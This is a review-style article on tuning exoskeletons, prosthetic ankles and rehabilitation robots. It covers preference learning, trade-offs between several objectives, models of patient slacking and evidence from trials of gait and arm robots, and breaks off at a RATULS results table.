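The method in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* adds a bonus for uncertainty to each setting's predicted score. Suppose one setting has a predicted score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while another has 0.7 and 0.6. If uncertainty is given full weight, the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so the algorithm tries the second setting. At half weight, the totals are 1.1 and 1.0, so it tries the first. The bonus shrinks during the session, so the algorithm explores uncertain settings early and later focuses on refining those with high predicted scores.

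### How well the algorithms predict choices

Tucker and colleagues first tried their method on a single setting, the length of Atalante's steps. Three able-bodied people walked 20 trials each, with steps between 8 and 18 cm long. After each trial, they compared it with the one before and could also ask for a longer or shorter step. At the end, each person tried the step lengths with the highest, middling and lowest predicted scores, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the lengths in the predicted order, which would happen by chance once in 216 times.

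In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) then tuned six settings of Atalante at once, including the length, width and duration of its steps. Ten values of each would give a million combinations, too many for the algorithm to score after every answer, so it considered only those along a random line through the current favourite and those the wearer had already tried. Six novices completed 30 trials in about an hour. The researchers then compared each person's predicted favourite with four random combinations, without telling the wearer. Four people chose the predicted favourite every time, one chose it three times and one chose it once.

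Their choices also showed why a single measure of steadiness might not suit everyone. One person preferred to walk with the body's balance point well away from the centre of pressure under the feet, as in brisk natural walking. Another preferred to keep the two close together, more like standing still. An algorithm that maximized either kind of stability would have given one of them a walk they disliked.

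To save wearers some of the work, Ung Hee Lee's team, in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), trained a neural network to rank torque profiles, using wearers' choices from the earlier touchscreen experiment by Ingraham and colleagues. During tuning, an evolutionary algorithm varied profiles that people had liked, the network ranked the variations, and the wearer compared a highly ranked one with their previous choice. The University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* reports that most participants kept choosing the same profile by the 45th of 50 choices. However, the network was trained only on choices by people without disabilities, so it might offer poor candidates to someone who walks differently.

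*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* used no earlier data and required fewer choices. Six settings controlled the timing and size of the torque at three points in the stride. Five healthy people, all familiar with the hip exoskeleton from previous studies, tuned it at three walking speeds. Sessions averaged 20.6 minutes, including the final checks.

The table shows how often people chose the tuned setting when the researchers paired it with a random one.

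| Experiment | Device | People | Settings tuned | Choices | Tuned setting chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues | Whole-leg exoskeleton | 6 | 6 | Up to 29 | 83% |
| *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* | Ankle exoskeleton | 14 | 4 | 50 | 88% |
| *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* | Hip exoskeleton | 5 | 6 | 20 | 90.7% |

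If people had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 50 percent, so the algorithms clearly learned something. But a tuned setting could beat a random one nine times in ten and still be some way from the best. In the hip experiment, people chose the tuned profile less consistently when the random one resembled it, which suggests that some apparent errors were near ties.

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, used a tougher test. Eight healthy people made 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with each option. The researchers then paired each person's favourite with altered versions of itself, changing the peak torque by 2 newton-metres or one of the timings by 7 percent of the stride. Most people still chose the original, but four of the eight did not choose it consistently when the researchers changed how long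 the torque took to rise. The researchers think people care less about the rise than about the peak. Twelve comparisons may also have been too few to learn six settings.

Their algorithm was also limited, as they acknowledge, by its assumption that the score rises or falls steadily as each setting increases. Such a score is always highest at one end of the range, so it cannot represent someone who likes a medium torque best, whereas a Gaussian process can.

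### The angle of a prosthetic ankle

People who use a prosthesis can also judge its settings precisely. Shepherd, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, studied seven people with below-knee amputations. The participants wore a prosthetic ankle with a small motor that could tilt the foot while it was off the ground. They walked on level ground and up and down a 10-degree ramp, normally for 35 trials of each. They tried one angle at a time and said whether they would prefer the toes higher or lower. A person's preferred angle was the one at which they were equally likely to give either answer.

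On level ground, when the foot was 1.5 degrees away from the preferred angle, people asked for a change in the right direction 84 percent of the time. The team fitted a cumulative bell curve to the answers, and by that curve people would choose the right direction about 98 percent of the time with an error of 3 degrees. A change of 1.5 degrees is roughly half a turn of the adjusting screw on an ordinary prosthesis.

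Compared with level ground, people preferred their toes 7.8 degrees higher when walking up the ramp and 5.3 degrees lower when walking down. The preferred uphill change ranged from 2.9 to 15.7 degrees across individuals. An ankle that made the average adjustment for everyone could still help, but it would leave some people far from the angle they wanted.

Tilting the foot to match the ramp reduced the highest pressures on the front of the residual limb by about 40 percent uphill and 50 percent downhill, but wearers' ratings of socket comfort changed only slightly. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that pressure may not have mattered most to the wearers, who may have liked the shin to move as it does on level ground. If so, a designer who relied on pressure sensors or comfort ratings would have missed part of the reason for the wearers' choices.

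The reliability figures come only from participants who could do the task. The team excluded an eighth participant, who could not give usable answers. Another had trouble remembering which direction was which, and several struggled to connect the words with what they felt. The participants were also unusually active. Shepherd and colleagues doubt that their procedure would work in a clinic, and recommend asking patients to compare two settings or letting them adjust the dial themselves.

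### Preferences that change with practice

In the touchscreen experiment, novices chose higher torques as the session went on, and the knowledgeable group chose higher torques than the novices. The two groups differed in technical background, so practice may not explain the whole gap. But if preferences change over time, a setting a person chose on the first day may soon stop suiting them.

Preference can still be a good objective even though it drifts. Poggensee and Collins found that practice also raises the torque that saves the most energy, so novices who ask for more torque over time may be responding to a real improvement in their ability to use it. Asking only once would be a mistake, but a search that takes under two minutes is easy to repeat.

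Pairwise methods adapt less easily because they rely on old answers. Rouse told ASME that his team's algorithm would not follow a change of preference and would settle somewhere between the old one and the new. Someone who once liked 10 newton-metres and now likes 16 might get about 13. A designer could give recent choices more weight, but the algorithm would then have fewer answers to average out mistakes. Researchers know little about how preferences change over months. Shepherd and colleagues ran some of their tests over several days and left longer changes to future work.

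### Tired wearers and first impressions

Comparing settings is tiring, and each answer gives the algorithm little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers could identify one setting among about a million only if every answer were correct and ruled out half of the remaining settings. Real answers narrow the choice much less, so a session either runs long or stops at a setting that is good but not the best. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, people rested for five minutes after every 15 minutes of walking. The researchers warn that older people and patients would tire sooner than their young participants. Fatigue could also change the answers, since a tired person may want more help than a rested one.

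Getting more information from each trial can shorten the session. Tucker's participants could ask for a longer step as well as reject a short one, and in simulations such suggestions sped up the search. An answer of "no preference" can also be useful. Tucker's six-setting method discarded it, but *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* counted it as one vote for each setting. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a split vote is most likely when the two settings' scores are equal, so the answer indicates that the scores are probably close.

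Another way is to avoid comparing settings that feel the same. Arens and colleagues (2025) tuned two settings of a soft back exosuit for lifting and lowering objects in 12 rounds. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* describes their Gaussian-process method as more efficient because it accounts for the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person reliably detects.

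Shorter trials also save time, but they give first impressions more weight. Ramella's participants had 20 seconds with each setting, and Schäfer's spent an average of 18.7. People may need nearly two hours to learn to use an exoskeleton well, so a wearer could reject a torque profile that feels wrong for the first 20 seconds but would work best once they had learned a new way of walking.

Practice before tuning and offering rejected settings again in later sessions would both reduce this problem. Tucker's participants could also repeat a trial and walk for as long as they needed to decide. But none of these experiments had people use their chosen setting for weeks and then choose again, which would be the best test of whether quick judgements last.

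### Settings that feel good and do harm

The most serious objection is that people may prefer something that hurts them later, since nobody can feel cartilage wearing away. Shepherd and colleagues note that a badly aligned prosthesis may harm the skin inside the socket and increase the forces on joints, which can damage the back and the other leg over time. They add that researchers have found it hard to link particular misalignments to particular injuries. Their experiment shows which angles people like, but it did not test whether those angles are good for them over ten years.

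The usual reply is to limit the settings the wearer can choose. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* restricted every setting to a range the researchers had judged safe in advance, and Ramella and colleagues kept the peak torque between 5 and 8 newton-metres so that no profile would be uncomfortable. The wearer then chooses freely within the limits. A designer could also limit estimated joint load here, as they might on an energy-minimizing machine.

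This is a good reply, but it means that asking the wearer cannot fully replace measurement. The limits in these experiments guarded against immediate discomfort or danger. Guarding against slow damage would require estimates of joint load, which are uncertain.

Limits on a device's settings can also hide what people want. All of Ramella's participants chose a backward pull that peaked close to the earliest time allowed, so some might have preferred an even earlier peak. Shepherd and colleagues had to extend the range of uphill angles for two people who wanted the toes higher than planned. When a wearer chooses a setting at the edge of the range, that is a reason to ask why the limit is there. The wearer is the best judge of whether to move a limit that exists only for comfort, but their preference is no reason to relax one that protects a joint.

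*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* proposes that in rehabilitation an algorithm could learn from a clinician's judgements as well as the patient's. This would add the clinician's knowledge of harms the patient cannot feel. But a single score learned from both would mix their opinions, and nobody could tell from it whose had prevailed. It would be clearer to let the clinician set the limits and the patient choose within them.

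## The case for several objectives at once

Janwani and colleagues argue that no single objective suits every occasion. Someone who normally wants an exoskeleton to save energy may want to walk faster when they are late for a meeting. A person's priorities can change with mood, tiredness or terrain, and two people may never have the same priorities. On this view, the machine should work out how much of one benefit the wearer must give up to get more of another, and leave the choice open.

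Tuning a device for one measure can leave others uncontrolled. Song and Collins tuned an ankle exoskeleton for walking speed alone, and young adults walked 42 percent faster. Lakmazaheri and colleagues report that the walkers' energy use ranged from 31 percent below normal walking to 78 percent above it. Faster walking usually takes more energy per minute, so the large increases don't mean that the device worked badly. But because the algorithm measured only speed, it could not distinguish speed gains that took little energy from those that took a lot.

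### Choosing the weights before or after

Researchers handle several objectives in two main ways. The first is a weighted sum, in which the designer decides in advance how much each objective matters, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so the algorithm has a single number to optimize. The second is to find the Pareto set and choose a setting from it afterwards. A setting belongs to the Pareto set if no other setting is better on one objective without being worse on another.

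Suppose a wearer has tried four settings. The designer puts energy and comfort on the same scale by dividing each energy saving by 20 percent and converting the comfort ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1.

| Setting | Energy saving | Comfort rating | Energy score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 14% | 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C | 10% | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
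| D | 2% | 5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

B saves more energy than C and is more comfortable, so B dominates C. A wearer who cares only about energy and comfort has no reason to choose C. The Pareto set is A, B and D.

With equal weights, B wins with a score of 0.725. With a weight of 0.8 on energy and 0.2 on comfort, A wins with 0.85. With those weights reversed, D wins with 0.82. Whoever chooses the weights therefore decides which of the three settings the wearer gets.

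The ranking also depends on the scale. If the designer had divided the savings by 50 percent, the reduction that Franks and colleagues achieved with their whole-leg machine, D would have narrowly beaten B at equal weights, with the same settings and wearer.

A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. If B were not available, C would be in the Pareto set, because A is less comfortable than C and D saves less energy. But C scores 0.5 whatever the weights, and at least one of A and D always scores 0.59 or more, so the weighted sum would never select C, even for a wearer who wanted something between A and D.

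### Speed and energy in older adults

Lakmazaheri and colleagues used fixed weights to tune an ankle exoskeleton for ten adults over 65. The treadmill matched its speed to the walker's, so people could use the assistance to go faster, to save energy or to do some of both. CMA-ES searched for the torque profile with the lowest cost:

cost = (time per metre ÷ time per metre in normal shoes)² + (energy use ÷ energy use in normal shoes)²

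Energy use here is the net metabolic rate. A profile that only matched normal shoes would score 2, and lower scores are better. Squaring the terms favours balanced improvements. A profile that cuts both time and energy use by 10 percent scores 1.62, while one that cuts energy use by 30 percent but adds 10 percent to the time scores 1.70. Without the squares, both would score 1.8. A lopsided profile can still score better if its energy saving is large enough. With a 40 percent energy cut and the same increase in time, the score would be 1.57, lower than the balanced profile's 1.62.

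The team gave speed and energy equal weight because nobody knew how much older people valued each, and they expected participants to want some of both. They considered using energy per metre in the formula, but it already depends on speed, so adding a separate term for time would have given speed too much weight.

Over four days, each person tried 96 profiles for two minutes each. In the final tests, they walked 8 percent faster on average than with zero torque. Together with the 19 percent saving per minute, this cut their energy use per metre by 25 percent. Eight of the ten improved on both objectives. Participants walked 3.6 percent faster than in normal shoes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

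One participant walked faster but used more energy with nearly all of the 96 profiles. Equal weights were probably wrong for that person, at least on those days. Two others said they tended to speed up near the end of the final session, to beat their earlier performance or because they were excited to finish. The speed people choose in a laboratory therefore may not reliably show what they want from a machine.

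It is also unclear whether including speed in the formula made any difference, because the experiment had no comparison group with a device tuned for energy alone. The algorithm tuned Slade's exoskeleton only to save energy, but the people who tested it outdoors walked 9 percent faster as well as using less energy.

### A map for each wearer

Janwani and colleagues tuned a hip exoskeleton without fixing any weights. Like An's device, it adds a fraction of the wearer's own hip moment after a delay. The algorithm tuned the delay, up to 0.375 seconds, and separate fractions, each up to 30 percent, for swinging the thigh forwards (flexion) and driving it backwards (extension). Three people walked at 1.2 metres per second for 24 trials of three minutes, while a gas analyser measured their energy use. Once a minute, they were prompted on a tablet to rate their comfort from 1 to 5. They could revise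 their rating during a trial, because people in the pilot tests had often changed their minds.

The first three trials used random settings. The algorithm, a form of Bayesian optimization, then kept one statistical map for energy and another for comfort. Before each new trial, it drew a pair of weights at random and looked for the setting most likely to improve a combined score by a worthwhile amount. Drawing new weights each time made it search for settings that suited different priorities. The combined score was:

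score = the smaller of w₁u₁ and w₂u₂ + 0.05 × (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the energy and comfort scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. The smaller of w₁u₁ and w₂u₂ counts most, so a setting has to do reasonably well on both objectives to score highly. This lets the algorithm find compromises that a plain weighted sum would miss. In the example without B, equal weights now give C a score of 0.275, compared with 0.156 for A and 0.078 for D.

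For one of the two novices, the trade-off between comfort and energy use depended mostly on one of the three settings, the flexion torque. The delay and the extension torque stayed low throughout the Pareto set. This novice was most comfortable with the exoskeleton off and used the least energy with flexion torque near its maximum. The other novice was also most comfortable with low torque. The experienced wearer liked strong assistance and saved energy with it, so the two goals conflicted little.

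The three Pareto sets barely overlapped, which supports making a separate map for each wearer. The only result common to all three people was that long delays were both uncomfortable and inefficient.

To check the maps, each person walked for five minutes with each of six new settings, in random order. Three settings came from the person's Pareto set, one from each end and one from in between. The other three came from the opposite set, which the algorithm had predicted would be bad for both energy and comfort. As a group, the Pareto settings did better for all three people.

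The team then compared the three Pareto settings in pairs. Three pairs, two objectives and three people gave 18 predictions about which setting would do better, and 17 were correct. The one wrong prediction was about the energy use of the novice who preferred the exoskeleton off. Guessing each order at random would do this well less than once in a thousand attempts.

This shows that the maps contained real information about the wearers, but the comparison settings were chosen to be bad, so the trade-offs on the maps may not be the best available. A harder test would compare the settings at the ends of each map with settings tuned for energy alone or comfort alone, using the same amount of walking.

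Practice may explain why the experienced wearer differed from the novices, in which case a map made on the first day would soon be out of date. With only one experienced wearer, the difference could equally come from a personal liking for strong assistance. Repeating the maps as the novices gained practice would settle this, but each session took three to four hours.

### Two measures of gait after a stroke

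The objectives can all be measures of gait quality, rather than energy or comfort. After a stroke, some people have dropfoot, which means they cannot properly lift the front of the foot as the leg swings forward. The foot may also turn inwards. In *Design and Control Parameter Optimization of Soft Ankle Exoskeleton*, Xiaochen Zhang (2023) built a soft device with cables that lift the foot and turn it outwards, then tuned it for two measures of gait quality at once.

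The tuning used a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which tests settings in batches. It ranks the settings in each batch by dominance. Among equally ranked settings, it favours those least like the others, to keep a range of trade-offs. It then mixes and slightly alters the best settings to make a new batch, and keeps the best settings from the two batches combined.

One person without a disability tried four batches of ten settings. The search found some settings that did well on both measures and others that favoured one, so a user or therapist could choose to suit their purpose. But the test could not show how well the method corrects dropfoot, because the participant could lift their foot normally. Zhang's team published a fuller version in 2025, which Liu and colleagues list as tuning two parameters of the ankle's torque profile. *Biplanar Ankle Assistance for Dropfoot Gait Post-Stroke*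 (Zhang, Fredriksen and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to people with stroke in a case study.

Forty trials are a lot for a patient, so the choice of algorithm matters. Janwani and colleagues compared their algorithm with NSGA-II in simulations where they knew the true Pareto set. Across 50 runs of each test, their algorithm came closer to that set with fewer trials. NSGA-II treats each measurement as exact, so a setting that scores well by luck can stay in the set. The statistical maps can correct such a mistake after more trials of similar settings.

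The statistical maps are probably less accurate in practice than in the simulations, because each simulated objective had a single smooth peak, which is easy to fit. Their accuracy also dropped when the number of settings rose from three to four, and many exoskeletons have more than four.

### Combining comments with measurements

Ratings from 1 to 5 leave out most of what a wearer could tell a designer. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the code that controlled an elbow exoskeleton, then revised it between trials using the wearer's comments, his muscle activity and whether he had completed the task. The team tested five models with one 20-year-old man, who curled a dumbbell, lifted a box and carried a heavy bag of water.

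Revisions that made the exoskeleton more comfortable sometimes also increased muscle activity. In the dumbbell task, the first program from GPT-6 Astra reduced activity in the wearer's biceps by 33 percent and in his triceps by 39 percent, compared with wearing no exoskeleton. But the help came on abruptly, and the device resisted him when he lowered his arm. He was satisfied with the revised program, which still reduced biceps activity by 33 percent but reduced triceps activity by only 21 percent. In the box task, all five revised programs felt better to him overall, although four of them increased the activity of at least one muscle.

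With so few trials, some of these changes could be ordinary variation between lifts. The trade-off is also hard to inspect. The models had instructions to reduce muscle activity while making sure that he completed the task, and to use his comments in interpreting the results, but the instructions included no weights, so nobody can tell how much muscle activity a model would allow for a given gain in comfort. With a Pareto set, he could at least have seen the alternatives.

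### Who chooses the objectives

Someone must still choose which objectives to measure, even if the weights are left open. Researchers made that choice in all of these experiments, and an objective they omitted could get worse without anyone noticing.

In *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, Choe, Chappell and colleagues (2026) show how hard it would be to choose one list for everybody. Nine stroke patients walked with a device that electrically stimulates the calf and shin muscles of the weaker leg. They tried 25 combinations of timing and strength for the calf stimulation, each for 30 seconds. After each one, they said whether it felt safer, more comfortable and more helpful than the one before. Thirty-six clinicians answered the same questions from videos of the patients walking.

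The team fitted statistical models to the answers and to measurements of how the patients walked. The settings with the highest predicted preference tended to have poor predicted effects on walking, and vice versa. Fewer than five features of a person's movement were enough to approximate what a patient or clinician preferred, but these features differed greatly from person to person. A fixed pair of gait measures would therefore reflect some people's preferences but not others'.

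Patients and clinicians also have different information, because the patient feels the stimulation while the clinician only watches the patient walk. Choe and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients and prosthetists preferred different stiffnesses for the same kind of artificial ankle.

The solution was to treat the gait measures as limits and pick the setting with the highest predicted preference among those that should not make the chosen measures worse. In the example with four settings, a designer might require an energy saving of at least 10 percent and then choose B, the most comfortable setting that qualifies. The method's settings had higher predicted preference than those tuned for walking alone, and they were not predicted to worsen the protected gait measures, whether there was one or ten.

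These are calculations from recorded data, and no patient walked with the settings the method produced. Still, limits have a practical advantage over weights. A clinician may find it easier to say that a patient's push-off must not get weaker than to say how many points of comfort a stronger push-off is worth.

### Whether wearers can use a menu

A Pareto set helps a wearer only if they can find a setting in it that suits them. With two objectives, one dial may be enough to make the choice, as it was for one of the novices. Adding objectives makes the choice harder because it tends to enlarge the set, since a setting stays in unless another beats it on every objective. If 20 settings' scores on each objective were unrelated to their scores on the others, the Pareto set would contain about four settings on average with two objectives and about seven with three. Janwani and colleagues expect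 that people will need an interactive search when there are many objectives.

Stewart (2020) proposed letting wearers adjust their walk in terms of the performance measures they care about, with NSGA-II computing the movements in advance. The evidence came from simulations, so it could not show whether a wearer would understand the controls or like the results.

Wearers should be able to use one dial, since the people who used Ingraham's unmarked touchscreen settled on both a torque and a timing in under two minutes. But if wearers can find a good setting by feel, they can do it again whenever their priorities change, so there may be no need to spend hours making a map first.

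The best argument for a map is that it can include things people cannot feel. A wearer turning a dial might not notice that a slightly more comfortable setting puts much more force through an arthritic knee, but a map could show it. A map that included joint load would be much more useful than one of comfort alone, though it would rely on the same uncertain estimates as all other attempts to protect joints.

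A map also holds only for the conditions in which the researchers made it. The three maps of energy and comfort came from level walking at a single speed. At the faster pace of a person hurrying to a meeting, each setting might differ in both energy savings and comfort. Speed was not one of the objectives, so the maps could not show which setting would get that person there soonest. Covering several speeds and slopes with the same method would take several sessions, unless the device could estimate energy use from its own sensors.

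None of these experiments gave people a dial to use in daily life. An experiment that did would test the main claim directly, because the device could record how often and in what circumstances its wearer moved the dial. If most people left it in one place, a single well-chosen setting would have served them just as well.

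## The case against minimizing effort in rehabilitation

The objectives considered so far mostly concern what happens while a person wears the machine, but in therapy the benefit has to last after the machine comes off. Someone relearning to walk or reach after a stroke or a spinal cord injury needs practice, and practice seems to work only if the patient puts effort into it. A machine that minimizes effort could therefore make every session easier without helping the patient recover.

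When a robot is strong enough to move a patient's legs through whole steps, the patient uses the least energy by hanging in the harness and letting the robot do the walking. An algorithm that minimized metabolic rate would therefore favour settings that keep the patient passive. According to *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (2026), purely passive movement produces no appreciable improvement in motor function, although it may change the soft tissues.

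### How a learner comes to rely on help

*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Patients can slack without intending to or noticing, although the word suggests laziness.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, based a robot controller on a mathematical model of this behaviour. Ten healthy adults walked on a treadmill while a robot attached to the shin pushed one leg upwards as it swung forward, with a peak force of about 6 percent of body weight. The push simulated an impairment by making people step too high until they learned to press down against it.

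The model predicts a person's effort on each step from the step before:

next effort = f × present effort + g × present error

Effort is the downward force from the muscles, in newtons, and error is how many centimetres too high the foot goes. The forgetting factor, f, is the share of the effort that carries over to the next step, and g is how strongly an error raises effort. In an earlier group of ten people, f averaged 0.76 and g averaged 0.80 newtons per centimetre. The leg behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 3.0 newtons per centimetre, so:

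error = (push − robot's help − effort) ÷ 3.0

Because f is less than 1, effort falls by 24 percent after every step without an error. If someone pressed down with 15.8 newtons and a robot then removed all error, their effort would drop to 12.0, 9.1 and 6.9 newtons over the next three steps. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* (2013), a review of recovery models, calls such a learner a "greedy optimizer" because the learner reduces error and effort together.

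Suppose the push is 30 newtons. Without help, the learner's first step is 10 cm too high, and the learner eventually settles at 15.8 newtons of effort with an error of 4.7 cm. The table shows what the model predicts if a robot gives 24 newtons of help on every step, or starts with 24 and halves it after each step.

| Step | Constant help (N) | Effort (N) | Error (cm) | Fading help (N) | Effort (N) | Error (cm) |
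|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 2.0 | 24 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 12 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 24 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 11.7 | 5.6 |

If the robot switched off after the fifth step, the next step would be 9.0 cm too high after constant help and 5.5 cm too high after fading help. With constant help, errors were smallest during training, but the learner learned very little. Fading help allowed larger errors, but they stayed below the 10 cm error of a first step without help.

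These are averages, and participants differed so much that the standard deviation of g was as large as its mean. The participants were also healthy and adapted within tens of steps, whereas rehabilitation takes months. Emken and colleagues call their experiment a starting framework and leave open whether the same equation describes recovery from one session to the next.

### Robots that keep the patient working

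Therapists have long tried to give a patient only as much help as the movement requires, which is known as assistance as needed. Emken and colleagues turned this principle into an objective for the robot:

cost = ½ × error² + ½ × λ × help²

The formula penalizes the robot's force but not the patient's. The larger the constant λ, the less the robot helps and the more error it tolerates.

The robot uses the model of the learner to predict the next error, which leads to this rule, apart from a small term for the known push:

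next help = f_R × present help + 0.78 × present error

Here f_R, the robot's forgetting factor, equals f ÷ (1 + λ × stiffness²). With the team's chosen λ of 0.1, that is 0.76 ÷ 1.9, or 0.40, so after a step without error the robot cuts its help by 60 percent while the person cuts their effort by 24 percent. The robot's help fades faster than the person's effort whenever λ is above zero.

The ten walkers made much smaller errors at first with this robot than without it. But its help never faded completely, partly because it kept reacting to the ordinary variation in people's steps. The team then made it largely ignore errors within three standard deviations of each person's usual step height, about 4 cm either way. Its help now faded to zero for all ten people, returning briefly when someone's step height fell outside that range. To test what the walkers had learned, the team removed the push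 without warning and measured the errors in their steps. This after-effect was not detectably different from the one after training without help.

Four people also trained with the robot's forgetting factor set to 0.90, so that its help faded more slowly than an average person's effort. The robot ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 percent of the push, and the after-effects largely disappeared. The result matched the model's prediction, though the test was small.

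Assistance as needed slows learning because it makes errors smaller. Some designers therefore amplify errors. In the model, an extra 15 newtons of push on the first step raises the error from 10 to 15 cm, so the learner's next effort is 12 newtons instead of 8. The same laboratory found earlier that briefly amplifying errors sped up learning in this task. Emken and colleagues recommend the method only where large errors are neither dangerous nor discouraging, which rules out many patients at risk of falling.

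A robot can also resist the movement throughout. If the push stayed at 45 newtons, the model's learner would settle at 23.7 newtons of effort instead of 15.8. But neither resistance nor amplified error is much use to a patient who can't yet make the movement at all.

Giving patients a target can raise their effort without changing the robot's force. *A Pilot Study on the Feasibility of Robot-Aided Leg Motor Training* had people track a target that required larger hip and knee movements while a robot assisted their walking. Both stroke patients and healthy participants used their muscles more with the target than without it.

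### Whether patients really slack

Casadio and Sanguineti fitted a model with a slacking term to data from a trial of robot-assisted arm training. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports that patients who slacked more recovered less movement. This fits the theory, but severe brain damage could both make patients rely on the robot and limit their recovery.

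*Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* (2013) found no such reliance. A robot helped stroke survivors and healthy people lift the foot as it swung forward. The researchers expected their steps to get worse once the help stopped, but neither group's did. The researchers think the stroke survivors stayed motivated because a display showed them how they were doing on each step. The healthy group mostly had no display, but they never had more than 50 steps of continuous help, which may have been too few for them to start relying on it. Going by the averages of Emken and colleagues, however, effort should fall within about a dozen steps. So either the help was too gentle to matter or people do not slack in every task.

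Measurements of energy use also suggest that patients do less when a robot guides them. Hornby, Kinnaird and colleagues (2012), in *Kinematic, muscular, and metabolic responses during exoskeletal-, elliptical-, or therapist-assisted stepping*, studied people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, who keep some control of their legs. Participants consistently used more oxygen when a therapist helped them step than when either of two robots did. Their muscle signals were broadly similar with all three kinds of help, but the study had few participants and recorded only one leg, so the extra work could have come from muscles without electrodes.

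Part of the difference may come from the movements the robot restricts. The commentary *Rethinking the tools in the toolbox* (2022) discusses the Lokomat, a motorized frame that moves a patient's legs over a treadmill while a harness carries some of their weight. The Lokomat mainly helps swing the leg, which accounts for only about 10 percent of the energy used in walking. Pushing off, supporting the body and staying balanced take much more, and the machine may restrict these in ways that reduce the patient's effort.

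### Trials of walking robots

Two early Lokomat trials are the main clinical evidence against guiding patients too much. In one, described in HealthDay's *Training with therapist improves walking after stroke* (2008), George Hornby's team randomly assigned 48 stroke patients who could already walk to 12 half-hour sessions with help from either a therapist or the Lokomat robot. Walking speed rose by 0.13 metres per second with the therapist and 0.07 with the robot.

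*Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat* (Hidler, Nichols and colleagues, 2009) reports the other trial, which involved people whose strokes were more recent. After eight weeks, walking speed had risen by 0.25 metres per second with conventional gait training and 0.12 with the Lokomat. The physiotherapy database PEDro rates the trial 5 out of 10 for quality. The assessors knew which treatment each patient had received, and the analysis did not keep every patient in their assigned group.

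Reinkensmeyer names only two trials in which robot therapy did clearly worse than its comparison. One used an early Lokomat that did nothing to prevent slacking, and in the other a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. There are probably three such trials, since both Lokomat trials fit the description. The Lokomat results are consistent with slacking but don't prove it, because a therapist and a Lokomat differ in many ways besides how hard the patient works. An earlier trial also favoured the Lokomat for walking coordination, according to *The Effect of Robotic Assisted Gait Training With Lokomat® on Balance Control* (2021).

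Across all walking machines, the results are better. Mehrholz, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke*, combined 101 trials with 4,224 participants for the research network Cochrane. Adding a machine to physiotherapy raised the odds of walking independently by 65 percent, or about one extra independent walker for every nine people treated. The reviewers consider the average gains in speed (0.05 metres per second) and in distance walked in six minutes (11 metres) too small to count as improvements. The evidence for greater independence after training ended was much weaker, and only eight trials followed it up.

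Machines may help most when a patient could not otherwise practise, which would explain the contrast between independence and speed. Cochrane's *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better* (2025) adds that people may benefit most in the first three months after a stroke. *Repetitive locomotor training and physiotherapy improve walking*, by Pohl, Warner and colleagues, studied 155 patients who could not walk and found that machine practice combined with physiotherapy improved their walking and basic daily activities. Without the machine's help, such patients would take hardly any steps, so they would have little chance to make an effort.

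In *Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke*, Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 100 people to four weeks of physiotherapy with or without a robot that moves the feet on two plates, keeping total therapy time equal. Both groups improved, with no detectable difference between them in walking ability or daily activities, although the robot group rated their health higher.

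The therapists in this trial made training harder in both groups whenever patients reached a target level of exertion and could still control the knee and lift the foot clear of the ground. They used the robot's passive mode only for people who could not contribute enough effort. If effort matters more than who provides the help, we would expect the two groups to have equal results, as they did. But many participants could already walk on level ground without assistance, which left little room for improvement on a six-level scale. The trial also had no group that trained with constant help, so it cannot show what the attention to effort achieved.

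### Arm robots and the RATULS trial

The largest test of an arm robot is the RATULS trial, which Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) report in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*. They randomly assigned 770 stroke patients with moderate or severe arm problems at four UK centres to robot training, extra therapy based on everyday tasks, or usual care alone. Robot training and extra therapy each took 45 minutes, three times a week, for 12 weeks. Success meant gaining 3 to 6 points on a 57-point test of arm function, depending on the patient's initial function.

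| Result | Robot training | Extra therapy | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 3 months | 44% | 50% | 42% |
| Success after 6 months | 47% | 54% | 44% |
| Average cost per person over 6 months | £5,387 | £4,451 | £3,785 |

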